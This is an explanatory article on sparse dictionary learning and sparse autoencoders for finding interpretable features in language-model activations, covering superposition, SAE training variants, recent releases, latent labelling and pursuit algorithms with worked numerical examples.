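# Sparse dictionary learning for finding human-readable features in neural networks

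## Activations, features and sparse combinations

Sparse dictionary learning rewrites data as sums of a few elements picked from a large learned set. Researchers apply it to the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output, which people can't interpret directly. They hope that each element will stand for something with a name, such as French text or the verb "left". Since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to do the rewriting. OpenAI trained one with 16 million elements on its model GPT-4, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Researchers still disagree about whether such elements are the network's own concepts or partly an effect of the tool's settings.

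### What a network holds while it reads

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector per token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* that the output of any layer is therefore the sum of everything the layers so far have added. Something added at layer 3 can still be present at layer 10, though diluted and mixed with much else.

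Reading such a vector one number at a time doesn't work in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the algebraic reason. If the vector is multiplied by any invertible matrix, and the weights that read it undo the multiplication, the model behaves exactly as before even though the vector's coordinates have changed. There is therefore no reason to treat any particular coordinate as meaningful.

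Neurons are the coordinates inside a layer to which the network applies a nonlinear function one at a time, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This gives features some reason to line up with neurons, so neurons are more likely than other coordinates to match features. Some features do line up with neurons. For example, image networks have neurons for curves, and Shi and colleagues describe neurons for French text. Deleting one of these French neurons raised the loss (the prediction error) of a 70-million-parameter model by 8%, but the same operation in a model a hundred times larger raised it by only 0.2%.

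Many other neurons respond to a jumble. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a single neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic. The observation is fairly old. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* goes back to a 2013 study of vision models, in which single neurons looked no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons, and to a 2020 study that found 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, on average, in a small language model. (Some work from 2026 disputes how unreadable neurons really are.)

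### Features as directions

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, the next candidate is a direction, which is a particular mixture of all the coordinates. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any tool has found it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A feature may still be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from features to activation vector, has to be linear.

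There are decent reasons to expect features to be stored linearly. A layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, which it could not do with most other formats. The first striking evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

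The same survey has a better example of how whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board off its activations with a linear classifier. The classifier was 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, which on its own looks like evidence against linearity. It was 99% accurate at predicting whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and worked mainly with the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

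Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, and one kind of recurrent network encodes a token's position by the length of a vector, so different positions correspond to concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, and that seems right. The weak version is so hard to refute that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis. Dictionary methods rely on a claim between the two, that directions make up so much of what matters in an activation that the rest doesn't make the results misleading. As early as 2022, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argued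 that assuming linearity would give only a partial understanding of a nonlinear network.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If every pair of features had to be at right angles, a network could represent no more features than its width. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks exceed this limit by letting the directions overlap a little. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that exponentially many features fit even if the network has to read each one back with a linear map. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

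Storing several features in the same dimensions causes few errors when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues give the smallest possible case, in which two on-or-off features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. This number is 1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off. Reading the first feature as the positive part of h and the second as the positive part of −h is correct unless both are on, in which case they cancel and h is again 0. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are on in one of every 10,000 inputs. A purely linear readout does far worse, recovering at most half of either feature's variance however rare the features are.

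Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces arrangements of this kind without anyone designing them. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. These results establish that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

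A network with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but these can also have other causes, so finding them does not establish superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features and the feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions are still at right angles. Polysemantic neurons can also arise from random starting weights in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Whether there is superposition matters for the choice of method, because older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which would be enough if there were no superposition.

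### The basic equation

Put the two hypotheses together and an activation $x$ has the form

$$x = \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \dots + \alpha_m d_m + \varepsilon .$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction (a vector of length 1), each $\alpha_j$ is a strength, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The set of directions is the dictionary. It is overcomplete when it has more directions than the activation has numbers. The combination is sparse when nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Which strengths are non-zero varies from one activation to the next.

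Two figures describe how well a dictionary does this. L0 is the number of non-zero strengths, usually averaged over many activations; if the method fixes the number in advance, people write it as k. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ captures:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2} ,$$

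where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and answering with the mean every time scores 0. The two figures pull against each other, since a larger allowance of directions can only make the best achievable fit better. Neither of them measures whether the directions are the ones the network uses.

Yun and colleagues quote an example from earlier work that decomposes the word vector for "apple" into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and 0.42 "other". Most of these terms are easy to interpret, but the largest is the catch-all "other".

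### A vector with two readings

Two dimensions are enough to show the central difficulty. Take a dictionary of three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and an activation of $(2, 2)$. Then

$$(2, 2) = 2\,d_1 + 2\,d_2 \qquad \text{and also} \qquad (2, 2) = 2.83\,d_3 ,$$

where 2.83 is $2\sqrt{2}$, rounded. Both are exact, so variance explained cannot choose between them. There are infinitely many more, such as $d_1 + d_2 + 1.41\,d_3$. A rule that prefers fewer active directions picks $d_3$, with an L0 of 1 against 2. So does a rule that penalises the total of the strengths, which is 2.83 against 4.

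The sparse answer is wrong if the network really had two features active, a tree along $d_1$ and a sidewalk along $d_2$, because it reports them as a single sidewalk-tree feature. But it is right if the network has a dedicated feature along $d_3$, as it might for "hot dog", whose meaning is not a combination of "hot" and "dog". The vector is $(2, 2)$ in both cases, so the data don't determine which answer is right. Preferring the sparse one requires assuming that the network itself combines few features at a time.

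A dictionary is fitted to many activations, though, and some inputs will show trees without sidewalks. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this point in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which is also the source of the sidewalk and tree example. A dictionary with only "sidewalktree" and "sidewalk" would have to describe a lone tree as a sidewalktree without the sidewalk. This is $(2, 0) = 2.83\,d_3 - 2\,d_2$, which takes two terms where $d_1$ takes one. Sparsity therefore somewhat favors keeping the simple parts in a small dictionary, but this effect weakens as the dictionary grows. With room for all three directions, the sparsest choice is to use $d_1$ for lone trees, $d_2$ for lone sidewalks and $d_3$ when they appear together, so that every input needs only one term. Peng and colleagues also point out that no amount of data will separate two features that always occur together.

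Elhage and colleagues thought of "cat" and "car" as features and "cat+car" as a mixture, but could not say exactly what distinguishes a feature from a mixture. They also warned that one activation can have several possible reconstructions when features are less sparse than superposition requires. Fitting a dictionary does not reveal when this happens. Shi and colleagues observe that a sparse autoencoder returns a reconstruction whether or not the network's features are linear, one-dimensional and sparse enough to recover.

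### From image patches to transformers

Sparse dictionary learning was used on images before it was used on language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of elements such that any small patch of a natural photograph could be approximated by a sum of only a few of them. The elements they found resembled short, oriented edges, much like the patterns to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. The method has appealed to researchers ever since because sparsity can produce recognisable features without anyone specifying what to look for.

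Two groups later applied the idea to word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zeros. To test readability, they asked three judges to find the intruder among five words, four of which scored high on the same coordinate. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the intruder is "identity". Across several kinds of word vector, the judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original coordinates and 71% with the sparse ones. Guessing would give 20%, so the original coordinates were already somewhat readable, and the judges still missed the intruder 29% of the time with the sparse ones.

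In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. They proved this under a simplified model of how text arises. As in the $(2, 2)$ problem, the vector can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, even when the weights are known. To address this, they made all the words share one dictionary of about 2,000 directions, with at most five per word. For "tie", the five corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, and they say that the final one or two often are.

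Arora and colleagues also explained why allowing more directions per word did not help. The length of the word's vector limits the strengths, so if there are many, some must be tiny and hard to tell from noise. *Word Equations* (2020) gives an example, writing "reefs" as 0.68 "islands" plus 0.25 "rocks" plus 0.18 "oysters" and so on, down to −0.0041 "witches". Still, a vector of 3,000 numbers with 91% zeros has about 270 active directions per word, whereas Arora and colleagues allowed five. Both methods started from 300-dimensional word vectors, and both groups found the results readable.

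Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the method to a transformer in 2021. They fitted one overcomplete dictionary to the activations from all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and allowed only non-negative strengths. One direction tracked "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At the input it responded to every sense of the word, but by layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb. A simple classifier using only this direction's strength scored 96.5 out of 100 (the F1 score, which combines precision and recall) at telling the verb from other uses, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This result covers only one word, which was chosen for display. Other directions tracked patterns that people would be unlikely to look for, such as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

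This line of work had not explained why a network would store features as sparse sums of overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* offered an explanation the following year, and by late 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere were training sparse autoencoders on language models to undo the superposition it described.

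## How a sparse decomposition is computed

Writing activations as sparse sums requires finding a dictionary, which all activations share, and strengths, which differ from one activation to the next. If the strengths are known, finding the best dictionary is an ordinary least-squares problem. Finding the strengths is much harder, even when the dictionary is known, because it means choosing which few directions to use. There are about $10^{176}$ ways to pick 50 directions out of 65,536. No computer can try them all, so every practical method approximates the best choice.

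Sparse autoencoders learn the dictionary together with a rule that estimates the strengths of all its directions in one pass. Pursuit algorithms start from an existing dictionary and, for each activation, add directions to the combination one at a time.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the baseline version, which follows Anthropic's work of 2023:

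$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a constant vector used to center the activations. It then takes the inner product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds an offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$, and replaces negative values with zero. For latent $j$, the value before that last step is the pre-activation, and the value after it is the strength $f_j$, which corresponds to $\alpha_j$ in the basic equation. The decoder multiplies each strength by a direction $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, sums the results, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. Each latent therefore has one vector for detecting its feature and another for writing it back, and the two can point in different directions.

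These matrices can be large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team published for its own language models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an activation has 4,096 numbers and each dictionary has about 65,000 directions, so the encoder and decoder for one layer have about 540 million weights in total. The team trained a separate SAE for each of the 36 layers, and together these SAEs have more than twice as many weights as the language model.

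To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights by gradient descent to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the decomposition sparser, so the usual method holds every direction at length 1.

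In Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release, SAEs with 16,000 latents needed 4 billion tokens of training text and SAEs with a million latents needed 16 billion, according to Shu and colleagues. A few activations, mostly at the first token of a text, are far longer than the rest and can dominate the squared error. *Qwen-Scope* filtered these out, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the release does not specify the threshold. The Gemma Scope releases instead leave out the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Figures for variance explained from different releases may therefore be based on rather different sets of activations.

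### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Ideally the loss would penalize L0, the number of active latents. But gradient descent requires a quantity that changes gradually with the weights, and L0 changes only when a latent switches on or off. The loss therefore penalizes the sum of the latents' strengths, which does change gradually. However, this penalizes the strength of the active latents as well as their number.

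Take a single latent whose correct strength is $x = 3$, set $\lambda = 0.5$, and write the loss as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x - f)^2 + \lambda f .$$

At $f = 3$ the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 1.5, all of it from the penalty. The slope of the loss is $-(3 - f) + 0.5$, which is zero at $f = 2.5$, where the loss is only 1.375. Minimizing the loss therefore gives 2.5 instead of the correct strength, 3. In general, the best strength is $x - \lambda$ when $x$ is larger than $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct strength of 0.4 would become 0, which is the purpose of the penalty. The penalty also reduces every remaining strength by 0.5, a side effect called shrinkage. Because $\lambda$ controls both effects, raising it to get a sparser SAE also shrinks the strengths further.

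Scaling the strengths back up afterwards only partly fixes the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept the latents that the encoder had selected for each activation, froze the decoder, and recomputed the strengths to minimize the error. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. The correction improved the reconstruction but closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty.

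### Separating detection from strength

A baseline encoder uses one number both to detect a feature and to measure its strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the Gated SAE, which computes two numbers, to remedy shrinkage. The latent is active if the first number, the gate, is positive, and the second number gives its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer reduces the strengths.

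A gate that is either open or shut provides no useful gradient for training. The training loss therefore penalizes the positive part of the gate's pre-activation and adds the error of a second reconstruction made from those values alone, which trains the gate to open for latents that improve reconstruction. The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by about 50%. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as baseline SAEs for a comparable reconstruction, even though the baselines had 50% more latents in total.

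The two numbers share most of their weights, and with this sharing the gated encoder is equivalent to something simpler: an ordinary encoder whose ReLU has been replaced by a function with a jump,

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built an SAE on this function, with a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent. They argue against the plain ReLU because a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Lowering the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ removes these false activations but also lowers every correct activation by the same amount. A threshold of 1, by contrast, sets a pre-activation of 0.4 to 0 and leaves a pre-activation of 3 unchanged.

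They also replaced the L1 penalty with the count itself, $\lambda$ times L0. For any single activation the loss stays flat as the threshold moves, until the threshold crosses that activation's pre-activation and the loss jumps. The average loss over many activations, however, does have a slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I \mid z = \theta] - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta) .$$

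Here $I$ is the rise in squared error from switching off a latent right at its threshold, and $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations there. Training raises the threshold when $I < \lambda$, which drops the borderline activations, and lowers it when $I > \lambda$. The program estimates the slope from the activations within a narrow window around $\theta$, using a straight-through estimator.

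The weakness of this design is that researchers cannot tell from $\lambda$ how many latents will be active. They have to train SAEs with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the ones near the sparsity they wanted.

### Setting the number of active latents directly

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE, based on a 2013 idea from Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Training therefore no longer shrinks the strengths, and L0 equals $k$ by construction, though how to choose $k$ is contested. The SAE also becomes fitted to the $k$ used in training, so its reconstructions get worse if many more latents are allowed afterward. Adding a second loss term with a larger $k$ during training prevents this.

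A bigger drawback, which Gao and colleagues acknowledged, is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) addressed this by letting the number vary between tokens while keeping an average of $k$ per token across the batch. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and the batch holds two tokens. The first has pre-activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and the second has 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight numbers, so the first token gets three latents (5, 4 and 3) and the second gets one. In a trained BatchTopK SAE, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker for the start of a text, which carries little information, used very few.

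Pooling would make a token's description depend on the other tokens in its batch, so BatchTopK SAEs switch to a fixed threshold after training. Bussmann and colleagues set it to the average, across batches, of the smallest strength that survived. With this change, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK throughout.

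None of these designs is clearly best. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall on OpenAI's models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU as good as TopK or slightly better on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than both on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but replacing the original activations with its reconstructions mostly harmed the model's predictions more. Each group found its own method as good as the others or better, so the differences are probably modest and depend on the model and the tuning.

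SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can find different concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that each encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts are laid out. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. In a TopK SAE the latents compete, which lets it separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for a concept whether that concept takes up one dimension or several. In their experiments, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the encoder's assumptions. They concluded that changing the type of SAE can reveal some concepts and hide others.

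### Latents that never fire

All these SAEs can end up with dead latents, which no longer fire on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. A latent that doesn't fire contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and tends to stay dead. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They also cite a 2024 Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

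Early methods periodically reset dead latents to random weights. For their TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues instead initialized each latent's detecting vector parallel to its direction, so that the latent responds to what it writes, and added an auxiliary loss. To compute this loss, the SAE takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error left by the live latents. This gives the dead latents a gradient that trains them to reduce that error. The loss has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the compute. In the SAE with 16 million latents, 7% were dead at the end of training.

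Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) instead applies a small extra penalty to each latent that stays below its threshold, which pushes it towards firing. It also initializes the offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation, far more than should fire in the end, and then gradually increases the sparsity penalty throughout training.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Shrinkage and dead latents are faults of training, but the sparsity objective itself has a fault that appears as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant to counter it. Suppose a network has one feature for punctuation and another for commas. Every comma is punctuation, so an accurate description of a comma uses both. An SAE can activate one fewer latent on each comma by learning a comma direction that includes the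 punctuation direction, so that the punctuation latent need not fire.

The result is a latent for "punctuation except commas", which is called feature absorption. If the same thing happens to periods and question marks, the general latent disappears and only the specific ones remain, which is called feature splitting. Both make the description sparser without making it less accurate, so you can't detect either one from the reconstruction error or L0.

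A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and requires the early ones to manage without the later ones. For a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss adds up the errors of all the partial reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert x - \hat{x}_{1 \ldots m_i} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1 \ldots m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ latents. (The usual auxiliary loss for dead latents comes on top.) If the punctuation latent is among the first $m_1$ and the comma latent is not, the smallest reconstruction of a comma has to rely on the punctuation latent. That latent must then fire on commas, so the comma latent has less to gain by including it.

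The ordering makes reconstruction slightly worse for the same number of active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the ordering also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same latents from one training run to the next, or from one sparsity level to another.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation it takes as input. Transcoders and crosscoders change the input or the output, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines the main versions. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and predicts the MLP's output, so its latents describe a step of the computation rather than the state at one point. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output, so the latents can describe the nonlinear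 part. A crosscoder uses one set of latents for the activations of several layers or several models, which helps when a feature is spread over layers and separate SAEs would each find a piece of it. A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas by predicting the MLP outputs of many layers from their inputs.

### What recent releases use

Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million latents. McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. A plain L0 penalty makes it hard to aim for a particular sparsity, so they replaced it with one that grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents and a target, such as 10, 50 or 150. They also penalized latents that fire too often, which eliminated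 all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

*Qwen-Scope* uses a simpler method, combining TopK with $k$ at 50 or 100, dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents, and the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues. With this loss, almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents. It covers seven models but only the residual stream, whereas Gemma Scope 2 also covers the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. Both used proprietary text for training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 on a public dataset, so that others can repeat the training.

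Anthropic's 2025 recipe combines JumpReLU with a penalty on $\tanh(4 f_j)$ in place of the count (for directions of length 1). The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengths of 1 and 3 incur almost the same penalty, whereas under L1 the penalty for 3 would be three times as large. The tanh penalty is close to counting the active latents, but it still has a slope at small strengths. The recipe appeared in one of Anthropic's research updates, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

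Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) changes the input instead of the penalty. An ordinary SAE with 50 active latents per token produces 25,000 strengths for a 500-token reply, too many to read. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversational turn and trained an SAE on these averages, giving each turn a single sparse description. In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents of a per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

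A language model compared the turn-averaged and per-token descriptions and chose the turn-averaged one as the more complete account of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time from the turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% from the per-token ones, which often contain specific words from the text.

Most of these ingredients date from 2024, and the newer releases mainly combine them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

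### From a direction to a candidate concept

Training produces directions without labels. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the corresponding latent is strongest, and look for what they have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen latents. For tens of thousands, researchers give the passages to a language model and ask for a short description. The latent is then a candidate concept, because nobody has tested whether its label is right.

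Testing a latent's label requires passages that were not used to write it, including some on which the latent does not fire. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all the strongest examples, and one earlier scoring method rated it highly, but it wrongly implies that the latent will fire on every other "stop". McDougall and colleagues test for such errors by giving a language model the label and a shuffled list of passages, some of which activate the latent, and asking it which ones do.

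Gao and colleagues used a procedure that takes less compute and needs no language model to write the label. It takes up to 16 passages on which the latent fires, trims each to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original strength, and substitutes wildcards for words that make no difference. The resulting patterns are the label, and the procedure uses another 16 passages to measure how many cases they miss. This works only for latents that follow simple patterns of words. Gao and colleagues also looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, and found that many, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept.

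Researchers can also label a latent by the tokens it promotes. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the model makes a token more likely when the final activation points along that vector. Comparing a latent's direction with all the output vectors shows which tokens it promotes. Shu and colleagues report that these output-based labels are more promising than input-based ones for explaining the text that a model generates. The two can differ, because an input-based label describes when the latent fires rather than its effect on the output.

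Researchers who already have a concept in mind can look for the latents related to it. *Qwen-Scope* describes comparing each latent's average strength on texts with and without the concept, and taking the latents with the largest difference.

### Solving for the strengths with a fixed dictionary

Sometimes the dictionary is fixed in advance. It can be the directions of a trained SAE, without the encoder, or a set of vectors computed from the language model itself, such as the J-lens vectors. Each J-lens vector corresponds to one token of the vocabulary, so it already has a label. Decomposing an activation then means finding a few dictionary vectors, and their strengths, that together reconstruct it.

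Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, does this greedily. It keeps track of the residual, the part of the activation that it has not yet explained, which at the start is the whole activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the loop:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every direction, and pick the direction with the largest.
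2. Use that inner product as the direction's strength.
3. Subtract the strength times the direction from the residual, and repeat until the allowance of directions runs out or the residual is small enough.

The residual never grows from one round to the next, and after each round it is at right angles to the direction just picked.

Matching pursuit can decompose the activation $x = (3, 1)$ using the three directions from the earlier example, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The inner products of $x$ with these directions are 3, 1 and 2.83, so the algorithm first picks $d_1$ with strength 3. The residual is $(0, 1)$, whose inner products with the directions are 0, 1 and 0.71. The algorithm therefore picks $d_2$ with strength 1, which leaves a residual of zero.

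On the same numbers, a one-pass encoder can count the overlap between directions twice. If its detecting vectors equal the directions, as they do when training starts with tied weights, and it keeps the top two, it selects $d_1$ with 3 and $d_3$ with 2.83, which add up to $(5, 2)$. Training can adjust the detecting vectors to compensate, but a correction that suits one combination of latents may be wrong for another. Costa and colleagues point out that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when the directions overlap little, and argue that ordinary SAEs tend to learn nearly perpendicular dictionaries for this reason.

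They also built an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder and trained it on images of handwritten digits. It reconstructed the images better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level they tried, and it kept improving as the dictionary grew while the others leveled off. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions, but the directions the encoder picked for any single image overlapped less. But the encoder has to go through the dictionary once for every direction it picks. Handwritten digits are also much easier to decompose than the activations of a language model.

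Matching pursuit can end up with the wrong strengths because it doesn't go back and correct those it has already assigned. For $x = (3, 2)$, it first picks $d_3$ with strength 3.54, which leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, and then $d_1$ with strength 0.5. The sum is $(3, 2.5)$. Strengths of 2.83 for $d_3$ and 1 for $d_1$ would give $(3, 2)$ exactly. The 3.54 was the best strength for $d_3$ on its own, but it is too large once $d_1$ is added.

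Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by solving a least-squares problem for all the chosen directions after every pick, which gets expensive when there are many. Gradient pursuit, which Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies proposed in 2008, is a cheaper approximation. It picks directions in the same way, but then moves all the strengths chosen so far a step downhill on the squared error. If $r$ is the residual and $S$ the set of chosen directions, the update is

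$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + a\,(d_j \cdot r) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ in } S, \qquad a = \frac{r \cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad v = \sum_{j \in S} (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j .$$

The factor $a$ is the step length that reduces the error most. In the example, further steps lower the strength of $d_3$ from 3.54 to 3.18 and raise that of $d_1$ from 0.5 to 0.75. With more steps, the two strengths approach 2.83 and 1, respectively.

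Better strengths do not make up for a questionable choice of directions, however. For $x = (3, 1)$, gradient pursuit gives the same answer as matching pursuit, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ are at right angles and there is nothing to correct. But

$$(3, 1) = 3\,d_1 + 1\,d_2 \qquad \text{and also} \qquad (3, 1) = 2\,d_1 + 1.41\,d_3 .$$

Both decompositions are exact and use two directions, so they have the same error and the same L0. Pursuit finds the first only because $d_2$ best fits what remains after subtracting the best fit along $d_1$. A small L1 penalty would select the second, because its strengths add up to 3.41 instead of 4. The list of active concepts therefore depends on the algorithm, even when the activation and the dictionary are the same.

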